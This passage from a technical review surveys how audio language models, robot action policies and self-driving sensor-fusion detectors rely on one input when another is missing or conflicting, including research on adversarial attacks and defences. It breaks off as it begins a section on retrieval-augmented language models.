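Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models detect vocal cues but don't rely on them. Their evidence is that the models' grades often changed between clips in which voice and words agree and clips in which they conflict. But a model that used only the words would show the same change, because it would be right when the two agree and wrong when they conflict. When only the words were misleading, GPT-4o-Audio's grades changed on 94% of emotion items, and its accuracy was 0.4%. Determining whether a model has detected the vocal cues requires examining its internal processing.

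### When the words give no hint

Neutral words remove the fallback cue without adding a misleading one. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could detect pain in the voices of people reading unrelated sentences. All of them performed at chance, even when given the same speaker's voice for comparison or 20 labelled examples. When the speakers put their pain into words, the same models scored close to the maximum.

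Most of the models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence. OpenAI's gpt-realtime instead answered "pain" for 85% of the clips without pain, although models given only the transcripts rarely gave that answer. Each model had a default answer, and the sound could change that default without helping the model distinguish clips with pain from clips without it.

Chen, Guo and colleagues found a similar default for emotion in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025). Six models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral or when the recording contained no words. If a model labels a distressed caller "neutral", it may be only because the caller's words were neutral.

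### Removing the voice without damaging the words

Silencing a recording or adding noise to it doesn't isolate a model's reliance on the voice, because silence also removes the words and noise makes them harder to recognise. Accuracy could therefore fall because of the lost words, even if the model never used the voice. Silence itself can also disturb a model's answers, which is why Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely.

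Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, avoid the problem by having a speech synthesiser read out each recording's transcript. This keeps the words but replaces the voice and its delivery and removes the background sound. They use one male and one female voice and average the results, so a model that judges gender from the synthetic voice will be right half the time. They then calculate two gains:

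S = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

H = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with transcript alone

The measure S includes any effect of synthetic speech sounding unnatural, and H depends on how the model combines text with sound. Neither problem affects the other measure, so a result that appears in both is more reliable. *VoxMem* (2026), a test of models' memory for conversations, uses a narrower control that keeps the words and the speaker's voice and neutralises only the tone.

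Peng and colleagues tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 existing tasks. Both gains (S and H) were close to zero on tasks where the words are usually enough. On questions about the whole recording, such as the speaker's identity or emotion, the open models gained an average of 9.8 points (S) and 8.0 points (H), while Gemini gained 27.7 and 23.8. On questions about details within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the open models gained only about 3 points on either measure, while Gemini gained 26.4 and 22.6. Audio language models therefore do not inevitably neglect the voice, and scores from older models such as GPT-4o Audio are a poor guide to newer ones.

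### Lost in the encoder or present but unused

A model may fail to use the speaker's voice because its audio encoder discards the information, or because the information reaches the language model but doesn't affect the answer. Probes help distinguish these cases, because if a probe can read the speaker's pitch from a layer, that layer still contains information about pitch.

Pang and colleagues found both problems in Audio Flamingo 3. Differences in pitch, loudness and speed were easier to read from the encoder's early or middle layers than from its last layer, but the language model receives only the last layer. Many cues also weakened at the connection between the encoder and the language model. The speaker's identity became easier to read deeper inside the language model, yet the answers remained poor.

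The gains from each repair suggest how much each problem matters. Fine-tuning the model on other questions about voices raised its VoxParadox score from 17.4% to 34.8%. Adding a component that draws on several encoder layers, depending on the question, raised it to 60.0%. Accuracy on pitch comparisons rose from 11% to 23% with fine-tuning alone and to 83% with the new component, which suggests that the last encoder layer had lost much of that information. A final round of training to prefer right answers over wrong ones brought the overall score to 65.2%.

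Gemma-4 12B has no encoder and feeds sound almost directly into the language model, so an encoder can't explain its errors. From the model's fourth layer, Peng and colleagues could identify with 97.9% accuracy which of two segments had the higher pitch, but the model answered the same question correctly only 49.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Several cues then faded in the middle layers, while others remained in the last layer but the model didn't use them. Using probes on the last layer, the researchers could identify with 96.2% accuracy which word a speaker had drawn out, but the model's answers were right 37.1% of the time.

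Probes make the gap look larger than it is. They are trained on the correct answers, and for questions about details, Peng and colleagues also gave them the start and end of each segment, which the models had to work out. A probe can also find information in a form that the rest of the network cannot use.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence through interventions on Qwen2-Audio when a text contradicted the speaker's voice. A probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly at the point where the sound enters the language model. The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of its input. Cutting the direct link between the false claim and a multiple-choice answer made no difference, apparently because other parts of the prompt had already taken in information from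 the claim. When the model wrote freely and the researchers kept every new word from drawing on the claim in the middle layers, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. The model must therefore have been able to use at least some of the information in the audio.

Audio language models can give spoken words less weight than the same words in writing. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired recordings with transcripts that had one detail changed, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats", and instructed the models to answer from the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when an accurate transcript replaced the recording. The model answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so poor speech recognition does not explain the difference.

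The prompt also affected how often Gemini followed the text. On the English and Japanese clips, telling it that the transcript was deliberately corrupted lowered the rate from 19.0% to 3.8%. Asking it to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%, so a step that seems to make a model use the audio can make it rely more on the text.

Training can recover much of the unused information. Peng and colleagues trained adapters in the layers where the cues faded, using questions about voices and sounds. On questions about details within a recording, Gemma-4 12B's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 66.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the cues they probed, each model's answer accuracy rose by about 27 points, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 to 11 points. Most of the improvement probably came from better use of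 information the models already had.

Strengthening one cue could weaken another, as with dropout in lip-reading recognisers. When Peng and colleagues trained only on the new questions, accuracy on questions about the words fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. When they also penalised changes to the models' original answers about content, average accuracy on those questions stayed within one point of its starting level.

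## Robots whose instruction becomes unreadable

When spoken words conflict with the speaker's voice, many audio language models follow the words. Robots that run on similar models, however, often neglect a person's instructions and act on what their cameras show.

A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it to imitate demonstrations by human operators. The instruction is the primary evidence for which task to do, and the images show how to do it. If the instruction becomes unreadable, the policy can fall back on the scene to choose a task, because some scenes nearly always appear with only one task in the demonstrations.

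### Four suites of simulated tasks

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built 130 tasks to study how robots keep old skills while learning new ones, and supplied 50 human demonstrations of each. The simulator decides whether a task is complete by checking goal predicates, which are conditions such as "the drawer is open". Later studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks, which differ in how much the scene reveals:

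- In LIBERO-Goal, every task has the same objects in the same places, so only the instruction identifies the task.
- In LIBERO-Object, each task has a different target, such as a can of alphabet soup, and its own set of surrounding objects. The layout gives the task away.
- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the starting layout reveals which one to take.
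- LIBERO-Long has tasks with several steps.

The layout can reveal where to reach as well as what to pick up. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found that in six of the ten Object tasks the target is in the same position in all 50 standard starting states. They then moved targets by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where a separate policy usually succeeded. The success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1% for one policy, X-VLA, but only from 98.2% to 89.5% for another, π0.5. A high score on this suite may therefore reflect a memorised movement for each layout.

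### Swapped and garbled instructions

Xie and Alanwar started the robot in the scene of one task and gave it the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. They used six versions of each instruction: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters, and an empty string. An episode ended as soon as the robot completed any of the suite's tasks, so they could distinguish a robot that did the wrong task from one that did nothing useful. They ran 21,350 episodes with a policy called OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

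On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes, whether it received the original sentence or a paraphrase. The rate fell to 74% with content words only, 67% with words deleted, and between 10% and 13% with random letters or an empty string. In these last two conditions, the policy carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. It succeeded only when that happened to be the instructed task, which is expected about one time in ten because there are ten tasks.

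This failure is worrying because a household robot with the same habit might turn on a stove in response to a garbled message. As with missing images, the training data contain no examples of the right response, which here would be to wait for a clearer instruction.

On LIBERO-Object, the same kind of policy ignored the instruction. When the instruction was swapped for a clear sentence naming another object in view, the policy completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed one in 0% to 1%. Random letters barely lowered its success rate, because it had not been using the sentence. On LIBERO-Spatial, where there were no other tasks to swap in, it averaged 61% to 64% success with unreadable instructions, nearly always succeeding on some tasks and nearly always failing on others.

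These results came from a separate policy for each suite, but a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four showed the same ordering. With unreadable instructions, it succeeded on 10% of Goal episodes, 82% to 86% of Spatial episodes and 100% of Object episodes. How much a network relies on instructions can therefore vary with the kind of scene.

π0.5 behaved much like OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, including the single default task. On LIBERO-Object it did not. It completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. When the instruction matched the scene but was unreadable, it succeeded 62% to 72% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0.5 had kept some dependence on a redundant instruction, and this hurt it both when the instruction conflicted with the scene and when the instruction was garbled. Xie and Alanwar attribute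 the difference to the training recipe, though the two policies also differ in architecture and earlier training.

Instructions can't replace vision in the same way, because a robot that has been told which bowl to pick up still has to locate it. When Xie and Alanwar blurred both camera images and added noise on LIBERO-Goal, completion of clearly instructed tasks fell from 97% to 11%.

### How much the instruction adds to the image

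The formula for what an image adds to a question is an example of conditional mutual information. For a robot, the same quantity measures what the instruction adds to the image. Write a for the action, ℓ for the instruction and v for the image, with H again for the uncertainty that remains:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v)

The first term is how uncertain an observer would be about the instruction after seeing only the scene. The second is how uncertain the observer would remain after also seeing the robot's action. The difference also equals how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the robot's action.

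Suppose the training data contain two tasks, "open the drawer" and "turn on the stove", in equal numbers. If both take place in the same kitchen, the image leaves one bit of uncertainty about the instruction and the demonstrated action removes it, so the mutual information is one bit. A policy that ignores the instruction will choose the right task only half the time. If the drawer is always in a blue kitchen and the stove in a white one, the instruction can be inferred from the image. The uncertainty and the mutual information are both zero, and a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss.

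Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that many robot datasets resemble the two kitchens, because operators repeat one task many times in one scene. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a visible drawer, which nearly always means that the instruction is to open or close it. Since H(ℓ | a, v) cannot be negative, the mutual information can never exceed H(ℓ | v). When the image predicts the instruction, both approach zero, which Lian and colleagues call information collapse. They use Bayes' rule to show what happens to the policy:

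π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) ÷ p(ℓ | v)

The factor p(a | v) describes what a robot would do given only the image, and the remaining ratio adjusts this for the instruction. If the image alone determines the instruction, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both close to 1, so the policy is approximately p(a | v).

To test this, Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images without instructions. This partial-input test shows what the data allow a policy to learn from images alone. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead took three policies trained with instructions and removed the instructions at test time. With instructions, all three completed 85% to 99% of tasks in every suite.

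| Success without an instruction | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained without instructions | 9.8% | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.0% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 10.2% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% |
| π0, its predecessor | 3.4% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% |

The first row supports the account of the data because images are enough on three suites but useless for choosing among the ten Goal tasks. The other rows show that policies can differ in how well they use the images. π0 lost most of its success even on LIBERO-Object, where a policy can reach 99.6% success from images alone. Part of that loss may come from the empty string itself, an unfamiliar input for a policy that always received a sentence in training.

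Lian and colleagues overstate the effect of information collapse when they say it prevents a policy from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies. With zero mutual information, training neither rewards nor penalizes such dependence, because the instruction and the scene never disagree in the training data. π0.5's behaviour under swapped instructions shows that some dependence can remain.

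### A coloured square that the policy never learned

The ordering of the suites is only correlational evidence, because the suites also differ in their objects and movements. Xie and Alanwar therefore changed the training data. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model twice on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, where normally only the instruction identifies the task. In one run, they painted a square in the corner of every main-camera image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The other run had no squares.

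With the squares, the image identified the task in every training example, so the instruction added no information about the action. The policy still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes where it conflicted with the square, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. If predictiveness alone determined reliance, it should have ignored instructions, as the LIBERO-Object policy did. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the other policy. Removing the square, or changing it to the instructed task's colour, changed the results by at most 5 percentage points.

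How predictive a cue is therefore does not by itself determine how much a policy relies on it. Xie and Alanwar propose that the training data determine whether the policy needs a cue, and that when either of two cues would suffice, the policy learns the one with a head start. In this case of modality competition, the instruction had the head start because the base model could already process it. On LIBERO-Object, the layout had the head start because the vision encoder already represented it.

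The head start is a plausible explanation, but the policy might have failed to learn the square even without competition from the instruction. The square covered less than 2% of the main camera's image and did not appear in the wrist camera's, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights for 15,005 steps. Training on the squares with no instructions would test whether the policy can learn the colours under these conditions. If it can, competition from the instruction is the likely reason it did not learn them before.

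### Why other LIBERO studies seem to disagree

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that policies "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points, less than most of the other changes tested, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the original. When the instruction named a different target, success fell almost to zero and policies often carried out the original task. Ide and colleagues found the opposite on LIBERO-Goal. Given another task's instruction, every policy tested completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of episodes and never completed the original one. The two results are compatible if reliance on the instruction depends on how much the scene reveals about the task.

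A policy can also be sensitive to words that carry no information about the task. Ide and colleagues appended two neutral words to instructions on LIBERO-Object. This lowered the success rate of one small policy, SmolVLA, by 32 points and that of a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus by 76. LIBERO-Plus also adds its own settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 85% of its instructions, so its tests of camera angle or lighting partly measured how these two policies handled the stray text. Removing that text changed the other eight policies' success rates by at most 8.2 points.

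In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to instructions across all four suites, and OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success, or about 2 successes in 600 episodes. This result is harder to reconcile with the others because the policy must have failed on LIBERO-Object too, where Xie and Alanwar found that random letters did no harm. Five of the seven policies kept roughly 60% or more of their success under the mildest version of the same change. Chen and colleagues suggest examining the format of OpenVLA-OFT's instructions, among other possible causes. Whatever the cause, a policy that ignores which task a sentence names can still fail when the sentence has an unfamiliar form.

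Fang and colleagues tested new instructions in familiar scenes, many of which involved objects that had only been background during training. OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.4% of the new tasks and carried out the scene's original task 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some failures could reflect movements the policies had never learned. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original target from one group of scenes, and average success on the new tasks doubled from 20% to 40%. The familiar object therefore caused many of the failures, but not most.

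### Making a robot use its instruction

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the same scene appears with several tasks, so that the image no longer predicts the instruction. *CAST* (2025) does this by generating alternative actions for moments in existing recordings and labelling each with a matching instruction. Even a few extra demonstrations can help. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and tested it on four neglected ones. The arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the neglected tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two.

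LangForce instead changes the training objective. It trains one branch of the network on images alone and another on images and instructions, and it rewards internal representations of the action from which the instruction is easier to predict than from the image alone. Average success in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes differ from those used in training, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. These trials used correct instructions, so better control of the arm could explain some of the gain. In a test on a real arm with a block colour absent from the new demonstrations, LangForce succeeded 9 times out of 30, compared with 2 for the ordinary policy.

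Fang and colleagues' own method, counterfactual action guidance, works while the robot is running. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

guided action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1.5, the guided movement is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm. In the version with a separately trained image-only policy, π0.5's success on the new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while the share of episodes in which it carried out the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Many of the episodes diverted from the original task therefore ended without completing the new one. Guidance amplifies the instruction's effect on the action, so it can change little if that effect is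 small. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with ω = 3.

Modality dropout, the standard remedy in speech recognition, made a robot worse at following new instructions. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with instructions removed at random and used the resulting model for both halves of the guidance formula, success on new instructions in one suite fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. The robot carried out the original task in 86.5% of episodes, up from 56.9%. Dropout helps a speech recogniser work without video because the audio still contains the words. When a robot's instruction is removed during training, it has only the scene to choose a task from, so it learns to rely on the scene even more.

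## Vehicles that lose a camera or a laser scanner

A self-driving car that loses a sensor can cope better than a robot that loses its instruction, because the car's cameras and laser scanner observe the same road. The scanner, or LiDAR, builds a 3D point cloud from the reflections of laser pulses. The points give accurate positions, but they are sparse at long range and reveal little about appearance. Cameras capture detailed colour and texture, which helps to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but they don't measure distance directly.

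Researchers usually test on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short drives through Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR.

### How a detector combines the two sensors

Many detectors merge the sensors in a bird's-eye view, a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe how BEVFusion, a widely used detector, does this:

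1. One network extracts features from the camera pictures and another extracts them from the LiDAR points.
2. For each part of a picture, the detector estimates how likely the visible surface is to lie at each of several distances. It then spreads the camera features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities.
3. It adds up the features in each vertical column, separately for each sensor. This gives two maps on the same grid.
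4. It stacks the two maps and passes them through further layers, which output each object's centre, size, orientation and speed.

Losing the LiDAR usually hurts more, in large part because of the second step. LiDAR features start from measured positions, but camera features are placed using estimated distances. If the detector gives a car a 50% chance of being 30 m away, 30% of being 33 m away and 20% of being 36 m away, the car's features are spread across six metres of the map. Some designs also use the LiDAR to help place the camera features, so losing it damages both maps. Training can widen the gap through modality competition, because learning to get positions from the cameras reduces the training error less when the LiDAR already supplies them.

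The standard score, mean average precision (mAP), also rewards accurate positions. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, describe the nuScenes rule, which counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m) of a real object's centre. Average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector lowers its confidence threshold to find more objects, and mAP is the mean over ten types of object and the four distances. If a detector recognises a car but places it 3 m too far away, the detection counts as correct only at the 4 m distance. LiDAR is therefore important partly because mAP rewards accurate positions.

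### Comparing the losses

In *MambaFusion* (2026), Narayanan, Sai and colleagues switched off one kind of sensor at a time. Their detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion, without retraining it, after blurring parts of the camera images to imitate dirt on the lens or randomly removing 90% of the LiDAR points to imitate dense fog or heavy rain. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues tested their detector, ReliFusion, with only the front camera working and with no LiDAR.

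| Detector and damage | mAP, both sensors intact | mAP, cameras degraded | mAP, LiDAR degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion: all cameras or the LiDAR removed | 74.9 | 63.8 | 50.4 |
| BEVFusion: dirty lenses or 90% of LiDAR points dropped | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |
| ReliFusion: five of six cameras or the LiDAR removed | 70.6 | 65.9 | 24.6 |
| BEVFusion: all cameras removed or one LiDAR beam in eight kept | 69.2 | 62.6 | 12.1 |

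Dirty lenses are milder damage than losing nine tenths of the LiDAR points, so the second row is weak evidence about which sensor matters more. The last row, from Dong and colleagues, is stronger evidence because the cameras were completely gone while some of the LiDAR remained. They ran the same test on five other detectors, and all six scored between 54 and 64 without cameras and between 5 and 33 with one LiDAR beam in eight.

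Kumar and colleagues also tested each sensor alone, which shows how much the fallback contributes. BEVFusion scored 35.6 with clean cameras alone, 34.1 with only the LiDAR thinned to a tenth of its points, and 50.1 with both, so even sparse LiDAR data made the camera images much more useful. With dirty lenses and a clean LiDAR, it scored 65.7, only one point more than with the clean LiDAR alone.

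The pattern of the loss seems to matter as well as the amount. BEVFusion did far better with a random tenth of its points than with an eighth of its beams, though the two tests used different setups. A likely reason is that random loss leaves points scattered over most nearby objects, while missing beams leave wide horizontal gaps.

Losing all LiDAR data can disable a detector even when its cameras still work. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, found that their BEVFusion baselines fell to 0.0 mAP, and Sadeghian and colleagues measured 12.4 mAP for a version of the same detector. BEVFusion can reach 35.6 mAP from cameras alone, so the camera images contained enough evidence for a better result, but the layers that combine the sensors had not learned to work without LiDAR features.

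When a detector combines cameras with radar, which returns far fewer points than LiDAR, losing the camera can do the most harm. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems and found that blurring or distorting the images reduced accuracy much more than disturbing the radar did. They attribute this to the systems' dependence on dense camera features and to filters that already discount doubtful radar points.

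### Training with sensors removed

One remedy is modality dropout, which Zhang and colleagues apply in three phases in their system, Grace-BEV. They first train a camera pathway without LiDAR, starting from a camera-only detector. They then freeze that pathway and train the layers that combine the sensors. Half the examples in this phase contain data from both sensors, a quarter have an empty point cloud, and a quarter have blank images. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network on the same mixture.

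Without LiDAR, the three detectors adapted with Grace-BEV reached up to 34.7 mAP, compared with 0.0 before. That is close to what BEVFusion achieves with cameras alone in Kumar and colleagues' tests, so the training seems to have restored most of the accuracy that cameras can provide. Accuracy with both sensors rose by up to 1.4 points. Training with dropout made some speech recognisers use video less even when it was available. There is no sign of a similar drawback here, but Grace-BEV also adds new components that could have offset one.

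The developer has to decide in advance which sensors might disappear and what the network will receive in their place. Training for those cases may not help with other kinds of loss. MambaFusion's training also removed sensors at random, but the detector scored 46.0 on a standard test in which the LiDAR lost part of its field of view, lower than the 50.4 it scored with no LiDAR.

### Estimating how reliable each sensor is

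A second remedy adjusts the sensors' weights while the car is driving. MambaFusion does this separately for each cell of the bird's-eye map. A small network takes in signs of reliability, such as the density of LiDAR points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth estimate and the distance from the car, and outputs a gate g between 0 and 1. Other layers estimate a variance for each sensor. With C and L for the camera and LiDAR features, the combination is:

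fused features = (g × C ÷ σ_C² + (1 − g) × L ÷ σ_L²) ÷ (g ÷ σ_C² + (1 − g) ÷ σ_L²)

When the gate g is 0.5, this is the formula for combining sight and touch. If the camera's variance in a cell is 4 and the LiDAR's is 1, the camera gets a weight of 0.2. If the LiDAR points then disappear from that cell, g might rise to 0.9 and the LiDAR's variance to 16, which would raise the camera's weight to 0.97.

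The formula depends on accurate variances, but MambaFusion's network learns to output variances that improve detection. These may not match the sensors' true errors, particularly under kinds of damage absent from the training data.

The researchers train ReliFusion on matching pairs of camera and LiDAR data and on pairs they have corrupted. Training pulls the internal representations of matching pairs together and pushes those of corrupted pairs apart. The network uses these representations to calculate a confidence score for each sensor, then multiplies that sensor's contribution by its score.

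The reliability scores account for only part of ReliFusion's robustness. Without LiDAR, a stripped-down version reached 5.1 mAP. Combining information across camera views and over time raised this to 17.2, improving the exchange of information between sensors raised it to 20.4, and adding the reliability scores raised it to 24.6. The scores gave no clear benefit when cameras failed. With only the front camera, ReliFusion lost 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for BEVFusion, but still scored slightly higher.

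Dong and colleagues add a reliability estimate to a finished detector without changing its existing parts. Their module learns which areas of the map have lost LiDAR points by comparing clean and damaged versions of the same scene. It then reduces the influence of those areas and tries to restore the missing features. With one LiDAR beam in eight remaining, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP only from 12.1 to 17.5. On 200 frames from a real test car, it raised mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night, with no further training.

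Both methods need examples of damage in advance, and Dong and colleagues trained and tested their module on the same eight kinds. MambaFusion instead depends on its developers choosing signs that change when a sensor fails. Point density, for example, would not change if the laser scanner produced an equally dense, plausible point cloud in the wrong place.

### Choosing a sensor for each object

A single decision for the whole scene can be wrong for some of the objects in it. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser pulses but still be recognisable in a picture, while glare hides a nearby van that the LiDAR measures well. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, therefore choose a source for each candidate object:

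1. Three branches of the network learn to detect objects, one from cameras, one from LiDAR and one from both.
2. Another part summarises the driving conditions. In training, this summary has to match a written description of the scene, such as its weather and time of day.
3. For each candidate object, the system collects the camera and LiDAR features around its estimated position.
4. A router combines these features with the summary, gives each branch a probability and sends the object to the most probable one.

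Zhao and colleagues train the router on simulated failures labeled with the correct branch. If they have degraded the pictures, for example, the label is the LiDAR branch. In their tests, the router sent most objects to the fusion branch in clear conditions, to the camera branch when the LiDAR failed and to the LiDAR branch when the cameras failed. In bad weather it still used the fusion branch for many objects.

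SARFusion scored 69.2 mAP in simulated fog, 7.8 points ahead of the best competitor in the paper's comparison. Other papers that use the same weather benchmark list stronger competitors. Dong and colleagues report 67.9 in fog for the detector MoME. In snow, Narayanan and colleagues report 67.1 for the detector RoboFusion, compared with SARFusion's 64.8. SARFusion's advantage in fog is therefore probably closer to one point than eight.

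It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from routing. In clear conditions, a single fusion branch scored 70.7, three branches without a router scored 52.4 and the full system scored 71.1. Using several branches without a good way to choose between them thus lowers the score, but the comparison doesn't show how a single fusion branch with the same training would perform in fog.

Routing requires the most preparation of the three remedies because developers must supply scene descriptions, simulated failures and the right branch for each failure. The system doesn't need these labels on the road. But switching branches helps little if both sensors have lost the same object, which is how Narayanan and colleagues explain MambaFusion's weaker results in snow.

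### Misleading a detector through one sensor

These remedies address accidental damage. An adversary can instead make a small change to one sensor's data, calculated to cause an error, while the other sensors remain intact. If x_i is the input from the attacked sensor, x_−i the inputs from the others and y the right answer, the worst change of size at most ε is:

δ = the change that maximises loss(f(x_i + δ, x_−i), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

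Intact sensors do not always compensate for an altered one. Kim and Ghosh (2019) showed in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* that even a simple linear model that combines several sources may not withstand noise in one of them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested deliberate attacks on models with three inputs, which for road scenes were a camera picture, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. An attack on any one input made an ordinary model miss most cars, although a model trained on only the other two inputs detected cars well.

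Their defence trains a model to find the input that disagrees with the rest, which they call odd-one-out learning:

1. They train an ordinary model on clean data and freeze the parts that extract features from each input.
2. They add a network that compares the three sets of features. It outputs four probabilities, one for each input being the odd one out and one for all three being consistent.
3. They add four ways of combining the features. Three each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything.
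4. The model averages the four combinations, weighting each by the matching probability. If the camera picture has a 90% probability of being the odd one out, the combination without it gets 90% of the weight.
5. For each training example, they calculate an attack on each input in turn, aimed at the current version of the whole model, including the defence. They know which input they altered, so they can train the comparison network to identify it while training the new combining layers to give the right answer.

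| Average precision for cars | No attack | Picture attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Camera-pair depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Reliability gate trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out training | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model trained without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

These scores are for two-dimensional boxes on an image, so they are not comparable with the nuScenes figures. The comparison with the gate is informative because both defences were trained on attacks. Learning to identify which input was inconsistent with the others worked much better than learning only how to weight each input.

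The method depends on the inputs containing overlapping information. On road scenes, the comparison network identified the attacked input 93% to 98% of the time. On cooking videos, where the inputs were pictures, motion and sound, it identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time and recognised only 67% of clean examples as clean. Genuine sounds and pictures of cooking can have little in common. Under attack, the defended model named the right action in 17% to 22% of clips, compared with 31% without an attack and 0% for the ordinary model under attack.

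Yang and colleagues limit their claims to digital attacks on one input out of three or more. With only a camera and a LiDAR, a disagreement between the two shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. The three inputs for road scenes are not fully independent, because two of them come from cameras. Someone who interfered with a real lens could alter both, and the LiDAR would then be the input that disagrees with the other two.

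Later work supports the general finding for cars with only cameras and LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) showed that an attacker can mislead camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, even though they rely less on the camera than on LiDAR. A removal test can therefore make a sensor look unimportant when it is still a serious weakness, because the test measures how much the detector needs the sensor's evidence, not how far false evidence from it can change the output.

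In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that combining a camera with a LiDAR usually protected a detector better against attacks than using one sensor, but that training on attacks against one sensor could make the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other. In their tests, training on attacks against both sensors reduced this side effect but did not make the detector much more robust overall. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists this kind of training as a countermeasure. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes measuring how sensitive a model is to each input during training and reducing those sensitivities together.

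All of these defences have been tested only against particular attacks, so a new attack may defeat them. *MMCert* (2024) offers a mathematical guarantee for models with several inputs. The guarantee holds for any attack that alters no more than a set number of elements, such as pixels, in each input. An attacker who controls a camera's entire picture would exceed that limit.

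## Language models whose retrieved documents do not contain the answer

A language model whose retrieved documents don't contain the answer can fall back on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters. This knowledge is available whatever the documents contain, as is the language prior that models use to answer questions about missing images.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents at the moment it answers, for instance to cover recent events or a company's private records. A typical system works as follows:

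1. Software splits a document collection into short passages and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It turns the question into a vector in the same way and calculates how similar each passage is to it.
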